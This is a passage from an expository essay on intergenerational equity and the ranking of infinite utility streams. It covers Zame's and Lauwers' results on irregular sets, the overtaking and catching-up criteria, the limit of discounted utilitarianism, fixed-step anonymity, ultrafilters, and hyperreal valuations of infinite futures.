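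If utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame needs only weak Pareto, but he has to raise the utility in every period without going above 1. To leave room for this, he considers only the streams with a utility of at most 3/4 in period 1, 15/16 in period 2, 63/64 in period 3, and so on. These caps rise so quickly that a random stream stays within all of them with a probability of about 0.69. He then raises the utility in each period by half the gap between that period's cap and 1, which is 1/8 in period 1, 1/32 in period 2, and so on. This shifts the whole set of streams upwards without changing its probability.

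Almost all the original streams tie with the benchmark. Each raised stream is better than its original by weak Pareto, so the raised versions of the tied streams are better than the benchmark. The set of tied streams and the set of their raised versions therefore can't overlap, but their probabilities add up to about 1.38, and the probabilities of sets that don't overlap can't add up to more than 1.

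One consequence is that some simple questions about chance have no answer. When two random streams are compared using Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, the set of pairs in which the first is better has no probability, only a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. This is true even though ties have probability 0 and neither stream has an advantage over the other, which would seem to make the probability 1/2.

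### Independence and definability

By Theorem 3, the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms with dependent choice neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Logicians establish such results with models, which are mathematical worlds where a given list of axioms is true. For example, Euclid's parallel postulate is true in the ordinary plane but false in hyperbolic geometry. His other axioms are true in both, so they can't prove or disprove the postulate.

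Zame likewise needs two models in which the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice are true. In one, the full axiom of choice is also true, so Svensson's ranking exists. In the other, which Robert Solovay built in 1970, every set of real numbers is measurable. If Solovay's model contained a complete ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity, Theorem 2 would give a non-measurable set of pairs of streams. Zame encodes each pair as a single real number by interleaving the binary digits of all its utilities, which would turn the set of pairs into a non-measurable set of real numbers. Solovay's model has no such set, so it cannot contain the ranking.

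Theorem 3 leaves open the possibility that someone could write down a particular ranking and use the full axiom of choice only to prove that it satisfies the axioms. Theorem 4 rules this out for definable rankings. A ranking is *definable* if some formula in the language of set theory is true of exactly those pairs of streams in which the first is at least as good as the second. The formula may also refer to one particular real number and to a sequence of ordinals, which are numbers that continue counting beyond the finite. This definition is very broad, because a formula can take limits or refer to all streams at once, which no computer program could do directly.

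Theorem 4 shows that the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms and the full axiom of choice are not enough to prove that a definable ranking is complete and satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. Zame uses a second model of Solovay's, in which the axiom of choice is true and every definable set of real numbers is measurable. Non-measurable sets exist in this model, but none of them is definable. If there were such a proof for a definable ranking, its conclusion would also be true in this model. Theorem 2 would then give a set that is both definable and non-measurable, a contradiction.

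The theorem does not rule out a formula that defines a suitable ranking. In the constructible universe, a model that Kurt Gödel introduced in the 1930s, a formula arranges all the real numbers in a transfinite sequence. We can use this sequence to settle the unranked pairs in a definite order, so a definable ranking exists there. But the usual axioms don't determine whether all sets belong to Gödel's universe, so someone could write down the right formula and be unable to prove from those axioms that it works.

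The result also depends on which Pareto condition the ranking must satisfy. If each day is either good or bad, weak Pareto only requires the stream of all good days to rank above the stream of all bad days. Zame describes a complete ranking that satisfies this and finite anonymity, in which the stream of all good days comes first and all other streams tie. With strong Pareto, Theorems 2 to 4 also apply when each day is only good or bad.

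### How much choice does it take?

In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without using probability. He works with good and bad days and needs only infinite Pareto, which applies only when there are infinitely many improvements.

He assigns a colour to each infinite set of dates. The set divides time into blocks, with a new block starting at each date in the set. One stream has its good days in the odd-numbered blocks, and another has them in the even-numbered blocks. The set is red if the ranking puts the odd-block stream below the even-block stream, and blue otherwise. If the set contains every date, the two streams are a and b from above, so the colour depends on how the ranking compares a and b.

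Suppose this set is red, so a is below b. Remove the first date. The odd-block stream becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is b. The even-block stream becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is a without its first good day. The odd-block stream is better, so the smaller set is blue.

If the full set is blue instead, a is at least as good as b, and keeping only the dates 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, and so on gives a red set. The odd-block stream then has good days only on 2, 6, 10, and so on, so it is worse than b. The even-block stream has good days on 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, and so on. These include all of a's good days except the first, plus infinitely many others. One swap makes up for the missing day, so this stream is better than a. The odd-block stream therefore ranks below the even-block stream, which makes the set red.

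The same method works for any infinite set of dates, so every such set contains infinite subsets of both colours. This makes the collection of red sets a *non-Ramsey set*, named after Frank Ramsey. Lauwers notes the irony that Ramsey's own refusal to discount the future leads to such a set. Ramsey proved in 1928 that if we instead colour groups of dates of one fixed finite size, such as pairs, there is always an infinite set of dates whose groups of that size all have the same colour. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's first model contains no non-Ramsey sets, so it can't contain a complete ranking with infinite Pareto and finite anonymity either.

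Dubey and colleagues derived a non-Ramsey set even from upper asymptotic Pareto, so limiting the requirement to more common improvements doesn't make the ranking easier to describe.

Dubey and Laguzzi proved that a complete ranking with infinite Pareto and finite anonymity always yields another kind of irregular set, called *non-Baire*. A set of streams of good and bad days is *open* if each member has a finite beginning that guarantees membership in the set. A set is *meager* if it consists of countably many pieces, each of which we can avoid by suitably extending any finite beginning. A set has the *Baire property* if it differs from an open set only by a meager set, and is non-Baire otherwise. Dubey and Laguzzi also found a counterpart to the restricted version of Zame's Theorem 1. If a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and its strict preferences have the Baire property,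 the pairs it strictly ranks form only a meager set.

The Baire result also weakens the assumption that Theorem 3 needs. Solovay's construction assumes that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinity, doesn't lead to a contradiction. As Greinecker and Nielsen note, Saharon Shelah showed in 1984 that the corresponding result for the Baire property doesn't need this assumption. So if the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms are consistent, they don't prove that a suitable ranking exists, even with dependent choice.

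The table summarises what a complete ranking with finite anonymity would yield. It draws partly on a second paper by Dubey and Laguzzi, *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020), which also cites Dubey's 2011 result for weak Pareto and whole-number utilities.

| Pareto axiom | Utility levels | Irregular sets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | any two or more | non-measurable (Zame), non-Baire (Dubey and Laguzzi) |
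| Infinite | any two or more | non-Ramsey (Lauwers), non-Baire (Dubey and Laguzzi) |
| Weak | all values from 0 to 1 | non-measurable (Zame) |
| Weak | all integers | non-Ramsey (Dubey), non-Baire (Dubey and Laguzzi) |

The ranking requires more of the axiom of choice than these irregular sets do. Dubey and Laguzzi describe a model in which non-measurable, non-Ramsey and non-Baire sets all exist, but no complete ranking satisfies infinite Pareto and finite anonymity. The ranking doesn't require the full axiom, though. Lauwers shows that a free ultrafilter, another non-constructive object, is enough to produce one, and assuming that free ultrafilters exist is weaker than assuming the axiom of choice. It is still unknown exactly how much of the axiom the ranking requires. Dubey and Laguzzi ask, for example, whether a complete ranking with infinite Pareto could exist in a model that has none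 with strong Pareto.

### An agent that has to compute

These results are discouraging for an agent that has to work out what it prefers. Some of the difficulty arises even if the agent is impatient and discounts the future. Suppose an agent reads two streams period by period and has to answer after finitely many periods. If it compares (1, 1, 1, ...) with an identical stream and declares a tie after 1,000 periods, it would also declare a tie if the second stream differed only by having a 2 in period 1,001, which would violate strong Pareto.

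But an agent that discounts can approximate its preferences. If utilities stay between 0 and 1, it can estimate the discounted totals of two futures as accurately as it likes by reading enough periods, and it risks mistakes only when the totals are very close. A perfectly patient agent with a complete ranking can't do this. If reading more periods could reduce its share of mistakes on random pairs towards zero, the ranking would be measurable, which contradicts Theorem 2. Even an agent that could read every period couldn't determine its ranking with a rule built from countably many simple conditions, because such a rule would give a Borel set and therefore a measurable ranking.

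These results apply to rankings of *every* possible stream. An agent that only compares futures from a fixed list can do much better, because it has only countably many comparisons to settle.

Lauwers thinks existence proofs like Svensson's lose much of their appeal because they rely on the axiom of choice. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a non-constructive existence proof to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is. Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find the treasure. This is a serious objection for a government that wants to use the ranking to choose policies, since it would have to state and defend its criterion.

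The objection is much weaker if the question is only whether a patient agent's preferences must contradict each other. Svensson's proof shows that they need not, even though nobody can write the complete ranking down. Someone who rejects the axiom of choice can reach a similar conclusion from the Suppes-Sen principle alone, because it is explicit and satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Its ranking is incomplete, but consistency doesn't require completeness.

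An agent can also leave gaps in its ranking until it has to choose between two unranked futures. It can then rank them either way, add what follows by transitivity, and keep to the result. This is a single step of Szpilrajn's method, so it can't create a cycle and doesn't need the axiom of choice. After a thousand such decisions, the agent still has a consistent ranking that satisfies both axioms. But it has to remember its decisions and work out what they imply, and agents that decide differently will end up with different rankings.

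Neither Szpilrajn's lemma nor this piecemeal method helps the agent decide *well*. Suppose one future has a good day on every even date, and another only on days 1, 11, 21, and so on. Good days are five times as frequent in the first future, yet the Suppes-Sen principle leaves the two unranked, because each has infinitely many good days on dates when the other has bad ones. Some complete rankings that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity therefore put the second future above the first.

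## What can be ranked by comparing running totals?

Counting the good days so far ranks some pairs of futures that the Suppes-Sen principle leaves unranked. Suppose one future has a good day on every even-numbered day, and another has good days only on days 1, 11, 21 and so on. After 100 days, the first has had 50 good days and the second has had 10. The first future's running total is ahead from day 4 onwards. This comparison requires no infinite sum, because each running total covers finitely many days.

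The *lead* of one stream over another after n days is the first stream's running total minus the second's, so it is negative when the first is behind. Economists have proposed several rules based on the lead, which differ in how the lead must behave over time for one stream to rank above the other.

Strong Pareto and finite anonymity don't determine how (3, 0, 1, 1, ...) compares with (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). Comparing them by adding up utilities requires a further assumption, *additivity*, which says that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. By finite anonymity, (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) are equally good. Adding (1, 0, 1, 1, ...) to each gives (2, 0, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), which are therefore also equally good. Strong Pareto ranks (3, 0, 1, 1, ...) above the first of these, and therefore above the second.

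Additivity implies that a gain of one unit is worth the same on a bad day as on a good one, so an agent who cares most about its worst days will reject additivity.

In *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), Basu and Mitra proposed a cautious rule of this kind. One stream is at least as good as another if its total up to some day is at least as high and it is no worse on any day after that. They proved that any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a weaker form of additivity must agree with every comparison their rule makes. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* describes rankings of this type as a core that any ranking with the desired properties must be compatible with.

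But the core is small. It doesn't rank a future whose even-numbered days are good above one whose good days are days 1, 11, 21 and so on, because the second future is better on infinitely many days.

### Staying ahead

*Overtaking*, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, ranks one stream above another if the first stream's lead is positive from some day on. The two are equally good if the lead is zero from some day on.

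*Catching up* asks for less. One stream is at least as good as another if its lead is never negative from some day on, and it is better if the lead is also positive on infinitely many of those days. Crespo and colleagues show the difference with two alternating futures:

- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

The lead of a over b alternates between 1 and 0, starting at 1. It is never negative, so the catching-up criterion ranks a above b. The overtaking criterion leaves the pair unranked because the lead keeps returning to zero.

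These names are not standard. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) uses "overtaking" for the rule just described as catching up, and "catching up" for David Gale's version, which allows a deficit if it shrinks to zero. Zame's overtaking is stricter than von Weizsäcker's because the lead has to stay above some fixed positive amount.

The choice of version matters when the lead is positive but shrinking. Compare (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) with the same stream delayed by a day, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Both add up to 1. The first stream leads by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so overtaking and catching up both rank it higher. Zame's version leaves the pair unranked, while Gale's makes the streams equally good. Gale's answer seems right, since finite totals can be compared without a special rule for infinite futures. Of these four versions, only Gale's always agrees with a comparison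 of finite totals.

Asheim and Tungodden (2004), in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, justify such rules by requiring that preferences between shortened futures carry over to the infinite ones. A shortened future here is a hybrid that follows one stream for the first n days and a second stream afterward. The hybrid differs from the second stream on at most n days, so it is better than the second stream exactly when the first stream has the higher total after n days. Under their weaker condition, the first stream counts as better than the second if the hybrid is better for every n from some point on, which gives overtaking. Their stronger condition only requires that the hybrid is never worse from some point on and is better for infinitely many n, which gives catching up.

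Ranking by totals comes from additivity, and neither condition favours it by itself. Asheim and Tungodden also use both conditions to extend leximin, which compares the worst periods first, then the next worst, and so on.

The conditions are too strong for the streams that add up to 1. Every hybrid is better than the delayed stream, but by an amount that shrinks to zero. Jonsson and Voorneveld therefore use a milder condition. If the shortened version of one stream is better at every length from some point on, the infinite stream only has to be *at least as good*. Gale's version meets this condition and ranks the two streams as equal.

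### Alternating good and bad days

Some economists object to ranking a above b, because both futures have a good day every other day and the preference looks like impatience. Lauwers, Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, and Geoffrey Heal have discussed the example. This line of work favours stronger anonymity axioms, which allow some infinite rearrangements and so make a and b equally good.

Jonsson and Voorneveld, crediting Bhaskar Dutta and others, point out that this tie conflicts with strong Pareto or with *stationarity*. Stationarity requires that putting the same day in front of two streams never changes how they compare.

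Suppose b is at least as good as a. Adding a good day to the start of each stream turns b into (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is a, and turns a into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By stationarity, a is at least as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By strong Pareto, that stream is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is b. So a is better than b, contradicting the assumption. An agent that accepts both axioms can leave the pair unranked, but if it ranks them, it must prefer a.

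Three axioms together require leaving a and b unranked. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* uses an axiom under which rearranging both streams in the same way never changes how they compare, even if infinitely many days move. Swapping days 1 and 2, days 3 and 4, and so on turns a into b and b into a, so neither can be better. Strong Pareto and stationarity rule out a tie.

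Overtaking leaves the same gap, but it violates the axiom elsewhere. If we shuffle the calendar so that ten of the days 1, 11, 21 and so on come before each even-numbered day, the future with the rarer good days then overtakes the other one. For a population of people with no natural order, it is a serious defect that the ranking depends on how they are listed. But an agent's days come in an order, and an agent whose preferences violate stationarity could reverse its preference after a day that was the same in both futures. For a single agent, stationarity therefore seems the more important of the two axioms, and preferring a is defensible.

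### The average lead

The long-run average rule, in the version Zame lists, divides one stream's lead by the number of days and ranks that stream higher if the result eventually stays above some positive amount. If one stream has good days on even dates and the other has them on days 1, 11, 21 and so on, the first stream's lead per day approaches 1/2 − 1/10, or 0.4. Any stream this rule ranks higher has a lead that grows without limit, so overtaking ranks it higher too. If the lead per day shrinks to zero, as it does for a and b, we can call the streams equally good.

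A finer rule averages the lead over time. Half the time a leads b by 1, and half the time they are tied, so a's average lead is 1/2.

Jonsson and Voorneveld get the same number from discounting. They take the discounted total of the daily differences in utility and let the discount factor d approach 1. One stream is at least as good as the other if, for any positive amount however small, its discounted deficit is below that amount for every d close enough to 1. For a and b, the discounted difference is

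1 − d + d² − d³ + ... = 1/(1 + d).

This is about 0.526 at d = 0.9 and 0.503 at d = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2. The limit rule therefore ranks a above b.

The two methods agree because the discounted difference is itself a weighted average of the leads. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the leads after each day, it equals

(1 − d)(s₁ + d·s₂ + d²·s₃ + ...).

At d = 0.9, the first day's lead gets a weight of 10%, the second 9%, the third 8.1%, and the weights add up to 100%. As d approaches 1, the weights spread over more days. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that if the ordinary average of the leads converges to a number, the discounted difference converges to the same number as d approaches 1.

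An average can settle even if the lead keeps changing sign. Consider these two streams:

- x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)
- y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...)

The lead of x over y is 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on. Overtaking and every version of catching up leave the pair unranked, and so does Basu and Mitra's rule. But the leads average 0, and the discounted difference is

1 − 2d + 2d² − 2d³ + ... = (1 − d)/(1 + d).

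It is about 0.053 at d = 0.9 and 0.005 at d = 0.99, and it approaches 0 as d approaches 1. x and y are therefore equally good under the limit rule.

### Close to 1 is not the same as the limit

The rule that Zame lists as "patient limit" prefers whichever stream has the higher discounted total for every discount factor close enough to 1. It prefers x to y because (1 − d)/(1 + d) is positive for every d below 1.

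Zame includes the rule among those that treat all periods equally, but it violates finite anonymity. The discounted total of (1, 0, 0, ...) is 1, and that of (0, 1, 0, ...) is d, which is lower however close d is to 1. So the rule always ranks the stream with the earlier good day higher. Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's rule, the two streams tie because the difference, 1 − d, goes to 0 as d approaches 1.

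The preference for x over y has the same source. Swapping the first two days of x delays one unit of utility by a day and gives (0, 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The discounted difference from y is then −d(1 − d)/(1 + d), which is negative for every d between 0 and 1, so the rule now ranks y above x.

Zame's slip doesn't affect his point that such rules leave almost all pairs of random streams unranked. The discounted difference between two random streams almost certainly keeps changing sign as d approaches 1. Some agents may want this rule. Both rules prefer the same stream whenever the discounted difference converges to a positive number. They differ when it converges to zero, where the patient limit breaks the tie by timing.

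### What a day's delay is worth

The stream x is y delayed by one day, with a utility of 1 on the added day, which is also the long-run average of y. Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize from such cases with an axiom, the *compensation principle*, under which delaying a stream by a day leaves it equally good if the utility of the added day equals the stream's long-run average. The axiom implies that x and y are equally good. It also explains the preference for a over b. The stream b is a delayed by one day with a utility of 0 on the added day, but it would need a utility of 1/2 on that day to be as good as a.

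Delaying the stream y = (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) by a day and putting its average, 1, in front gives x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which is neither better nor worse than y. Suppose x were better. Putting a 1 in front of each stream gives (1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and x, so by stationarity (1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) is better than x and hence better than y. But it differs from y only in the first two days, which add up to 2 in both streams, so additivity and finite anonymity make the two equally good. Assuming that y is better leads to the same contradiction. An agent who accepts these three axioms must therefore treat x and y as equally good or leave them unranked.

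Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle agrees with the limit rule on every pair whose daily differences either have a finite total or eventually repeat in a cycle. The pair a and b and the pair x and y both meet this condition.

The proof uses the fact that each day's difference is the current lead minus the previous one. For x and y, the leads form the stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...). Delaying it by a day with a 0 in front gives (0, 1, −1, 1, ...). Subtracting the delayed stream from the original gives (1, −2, 2, −2, ...), the daily differences between x and y. By additivity, x ranks against y as the stream of leads ranks against its delayed version. The leads average 0, so delaying them with a compensation of 0 makes no difference, and x and y tie. If the leads had a positive average, a compensation of 0 would be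 too little and x would be better.

The case for the principle is weaker when a stream is irregular. The stream (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) has a long-run average of 1/2, but its runs of good and bad days get longer and longer. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that if every long enough stretch of a stream has about the same average, the more familiar axioms, including their continuity condition, rule out any compensation other than that average. This stream isn't regular in that way, so it is a further assumption that 1/2 is the right compensation for delaying it.

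The table compares the rules, all of which satisfy additivity and stationarity. "Finite totals" means that a rule ranks streams by their totals whenever these are finite and treats equal totals as a tie.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | Finite totals | a and b | x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Mitra's rule | yes | yes | no | unranked | unranked |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | no | unranked | unranked |
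| Catching up | yes | yes | no | a better | unranked |
| Catching up, Gale's version | yes | yes | yes | a better | unranked |
| Long-run average | no | yes | no | tied | tied |
| Higher for all factors near 1 | yes | no | no | a better | x better |
| Limit of discounted differences | yes | yes | yes | a better | tied |

### Where the limit rule stops

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that the limit rule never reverses a preference of Basu and Mitra's rule or of either version of catching up. But it can tie two futures when catching up prefers one. Suppose one future has good days on days 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., and another has each of them one day later. The first future's running total leads by 1 on days 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and is otherwise level, so catching up prefers it. Days with a lead become so rare that the average lead is 0, so the limit rule ties the two. An agent that uses the limit rule is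 therefore indifferent to infinitely many good days each arriving a day late, if they are rare enough.

The limit rule also leaves some pairs of streams unranked when long-run averages don't exist. One of Jonsson and Voorneveld's examples is a stream that is good except on days 1 to 3, 6 to 11, 24 to 47, 120 to 239, and so on. Each later bad stretch lasts as long as all the time before it, so the share of good days falls to about one half by its end. The good stretches that follow are longer and bring the share back towards 1. Because the stream has no long-run average, no single compensation exactly offsets a day's delay. The limit rule ranks the delayed stream below the original if the compensation is 3/4 or less, and above it if the compensation is 1 or more. For anything in between, the two streams are unranked, because the discounted difference between them keeps changing sign as d approaches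 1.

### No score preserves overtaking

A score *preserves* overtaking if it gives one stream a higher number than another whenever overtaking ranks the first above the second. It may give any numbers to streams that overtaking leaves unranked. Even so, no such score exists. The published theorem of Crespo and colleagues covers only scores that satisfy finite anonymity, but their 2007 working paper proves the result without that condition, for any set of at least two utility levels.

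The streams from Basu and Mitra's impossibility proof, one pair for every number z between 0 and 1, show why. The upper stream of each pair has one more good day than the lower, so its lead is 1 from that day on. For any larger number w, the lower stream for w is better than the upper stream for z on infinitely many days and worse on at most one, so its lead is also positive from some day on. Overtaking therefore ranks the streams in the same order as before, which leads to the same contradiction. The better days outweigh the one worse day in the running total, so the proof no longer needs finite anonymity to swap days.

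Every other rule in the table except the long-run average ranks these streams the same way, so no score preserves their rankings either. The limit rule assigns numbers to pairs of streams. It puts a ahead of b by 1/2, and if b were ahead of a third stream by 1, a would be ahead of the third by 3/2. Some differences are infinite, and the theorem shows that no assignment of one real number to each stream can preserve all these preferences.

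The long-run average avoids this problem because it ranks the two streams in each pair equally. When utilities stay within fixed bounds, scoring each stream by the lower limit of its running average preserves this ranking. The lower limit is the highest level that the average eventually stays above or approaches from below.

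## Can the remaining gaps in the ranking be closed?

Overtaking and the other explicit rules that satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity leave some pairs of futures unranked, usually because the difference between their running totals keeps changing sign. We can rank more pairs by strengthening finite anonymity, so that some infinite rearrangements also leave a future equally good, or by deciding in advance which days' running totals count.

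Two streams from the comparison of running totals are a good test for both:

- x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)
- y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...)

The cumulative lead of x over y alternates between 1 and −1, so overtaking does not rank them. The limit rule ranks them equally, and every agent that discounts prefers x.

### Which infinite rearrangements are harmless?

A stronger anonymity axiom can't cover every infinite rearrangement without contradicting strong Pareto. *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility* (Lauwers, 2010) explains which rearrangements cause this contradiction.

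A rearrangement gives each day the utility that some day had before. From any day, we can trace which day its new utility came from, then where that day's new utility came from, and so on. If the trail returns to its starting point, the days along it form a finite cycle. These days only exchange utilities among themselves, so their total stays the same and no day can gain unless another loses. A rearrangement made up entirely of finite cycles therefore never conflicts with strong Pareto.

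A trail that never returns always allows a conflict. For example, the stream b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) can be rearranged so that day 1 gets the utility of day 2, each even day gets the utility of the next even day, and each later odd day gets the utility of the odd day before it. The result is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is better than b on day 1 and the same on every other day. The trail from day 1 runs through days 2, 4, 6 and so on forever, so no day has to lose utility to offset day 1's gain.

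Requiring only weak Pareto doesn't help if utilities can take any value in an interval, because the same rearrangement turns (1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, ...) into (3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, ...), which is better on every day.

Rearrangements that are harmless on their own can conflict when an agent accepts more than one. Suppose one rearrangement swaps days 1 and 2, days 3 and 4, and so on. Another leaves day 1 alone and swaps days 2 and 3, days 4 and 5, and so on. Both consist of finite cycles. The first turns b into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and the second turns that into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which beats b. An agent that respects strong Pareto can therefore be indifferent to either set of swaps, but not to both.

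The choice between them determines whether x or y ranks higher. If the swaps start with days 1 and 2, y is as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), which is better than x on day 1 and equal to it afterwards, so y ranks higher. If they start with days 2 and 3, x is as good as (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which is better than y on day 1 and equal to it afterwards, so x ranks higher.

### Counting in fixed steps

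Most of the literature on stronger anonymity uses *fixed-step* rearrangements. These divide the calendar into blocks of equal length, starting from day 1, and move utilities only within blocks. An agent that accepts anonymity for these rearrangements doesn't care about the order of days within each week, even if every week is reordered. Every finite rearrangement is also a fixed-step one, because a long enough first block contains all the days that move. Fixed-step rearrangements never conflict with each other, since combining one that uses blocks of 2 days with one that uses blocks of 7 gives a rearrangement within blocks of 14.

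*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) describes a matching rule for running totals. One stream is at least as good as another if, for some number k, its running total is, from some point on, at least as high on days k, 2k, 3k and so on. *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity* (Kamaga and Kojima 2010) derives such a rule from a condition on streams shortened at regular intervals. *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up* (Asheim and Banerjee 2010) gives axioms that also work if the agent compares finite futures by leximin instead of adding up utilities.

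The fixed-step rule keeps all of overtaking's strict preferences, but it can't keep all of catching up's. Catching up ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), while the fixed-step rule ties them because their running totals are equal on every even day. Any rule with fixed-step anonymity must also tie them. *The Impossibility of a Fixed-step Anonymous Extension of the Catching-up Criterion* (Kamaga, 2013) re-examines this conflict.

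The fixed-step rule ranks y above x, because y is ahead by 1 on every even day. No value of k reverses this, since every k has infinitely many even multiples. But every discounter, however patient, prefers x, so the rule is hard to defend as the limit of increasingly patient discounting.

It also violates stationarity, because a shared first day can reverse its ranking. Put a day of utility 0 in front of both x and y:

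| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of (0, x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total of (0, y) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Now (0, x) is ahead of (0, y) on every even day, so the agent prefers it. Once the first day has passed, an agent that starts counting again from the present prefers y. If it began with (0, y), it would give up half a unit of utility on some later day to switch to (0, x), and the next day it would give up another half to switch back, ending up with its original future minus one unit.

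The agent can avoid this by always counting from the same date. But then its preference between x and y depends on whether that date was an odd or even number of days ago, which seems a poor reason to prefer either.

### The strongest possible anonymity

In 2007, Mitra and Basu asked whether any collection of rearrangements larger than the fixed-step one is compatible with Pareto. Lauwers showed that the fixed-step collection can be enlarged. For example, suppose the calendar is divided after days 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, where the nth number is 1 × 2 × ... × n. The larger collection contains every rearrangement that, from some point on, never moves a utility across one of these divisions. It includes all fixed-step rearrangements, because these numbers are eventually all multiples of any given k. It also includes many other rearrangements, and all their cycles are finite.

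Lauwers then looked for a collection of rearrangements that can't be enlarged without conflicting with Pareto. He considered collections that are closed under combination and, whenever they contain a rearrangement, also contain every other way of shuffling the days within its cycles. He proved that the largest Pareto-compatible collections of this kind correspond to ultrafilters on the ways of dividing the calendar into finite pieces. These ultrafilters are non-constructive, so nobody can explicitly describe the strongest anonymity axiom.

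Lauwers reads this as a further defence of fixed-step anonymity, which is explicit and ranks more pairs than finite anonymity. But being explicit doesn't single out the fixed-step version, because the collection based on days 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on is also explicit and gives a stronger axiom.

Even the strongest anonymity axiom wouldn't complete the ranking. Like finite anonymity, it doesn't determine how (3, 0, 1, 1, ...) compares with (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), with or without strong Pareto.

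### Decisive sets of days

The second approach does complete the ranking. It uses a *free ultrafilter*, which classifies every set of days as either decisive or not decisive. The classification has to follow four rules:

- A set that contains all but finitely many days is decisive.
- A set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
- The days that two decisive sets have in common also form a decisive set.
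- For every set of days, either that set or the set of all remaining days is decisive, but not both.

A stream x is then at least as good as a stream y if the days on which x's running total is at least as high as y's form a decisive set. The last rule makes this ranking complete. If those days are not decisive, the remaining days are, and y is ahead on all of them. The third rule makes the ranking transitive. If x is level with or ahead of y on one decisive set of days, and y is level with or ahead of z on another, then x is level with or ahead of z on all the days the two sets share.

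The ranking satisfies strong Pareto because a stream that is better on one day and never worse has a positive lead from that day on, and those days are decisive. It satisfies finite anonymity because rearranging the first 100 days does not change any running total from day 100 onwards.

For x and y, however, the running total of x is ahead on odd days and that of y is ahead on even days, so x is better if the odd days are decisive and y is better if the even days are. Exactly one of these sets is decisive, but the four rules allow either. An agent's patience and its preference for higher utility give no reason to choose one over the other. The fixed-step rule already settles part of this choice, since it treats the multiples of every k as decisive.

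The choice of ultrafilter can determine which of two futures is better. Suppose one future has a utility of 1 on every day whose number begins with the digit 1 (days 1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199, and so on) and 0 on all other days. Another has a utility of 0.3 every day. After 199 days, the first has a total of 111 and the second 59.7. After 999 days, the first still has 111, but the second has 299.7. Lauwers uses this set of days to show how an average can depend on the ultrafilter. The share of days with utility 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, and different ultrafilters can assign it any value in that range. Depending on the ultrafilter, the first future can be better or worse than the second by more than any finite amount.

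An agent can settle individual cases itself, for example by declaring the even days decisive. But it can't write down a whole ultrafilter, because its existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice. We should expect this, since Zame's theorem applies to any complete ranking with these properties. The reversal after a shared day also remains, whichever set is decisive, because delaying x and y by a day moves x's lead from the odd days to the even ones.

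### Infinite numbers as values

An ultrafilter also lets us assign values to infinite futures. The *hyperreal numbers* extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers, and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a decisive set of places. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), Toby Ord takes the value of a stream to be the hyperreal represented by its sequence of running totals. He credits the economist Marcus Pivato with proposing and exploring this method in a 2008 working paper. Ord had independently suggested it in 2004 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed it in *Infinite Ethics* (2011).

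The running totals of (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the number they represent ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, ...) is worth ω − 1. This method gives every stream a score, and the scores satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. They are consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem, which only rules out scores that are real numbers.

Values give more information than a ranking. For example, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life could last forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. People usually consider this future no worse than one without hibernation, since both contain infinitely many years of experience. In Ord's framework, the value of the hibernating future may be only about the logarithm of ω, an infinitely small fraction of the value of constant flourishing.

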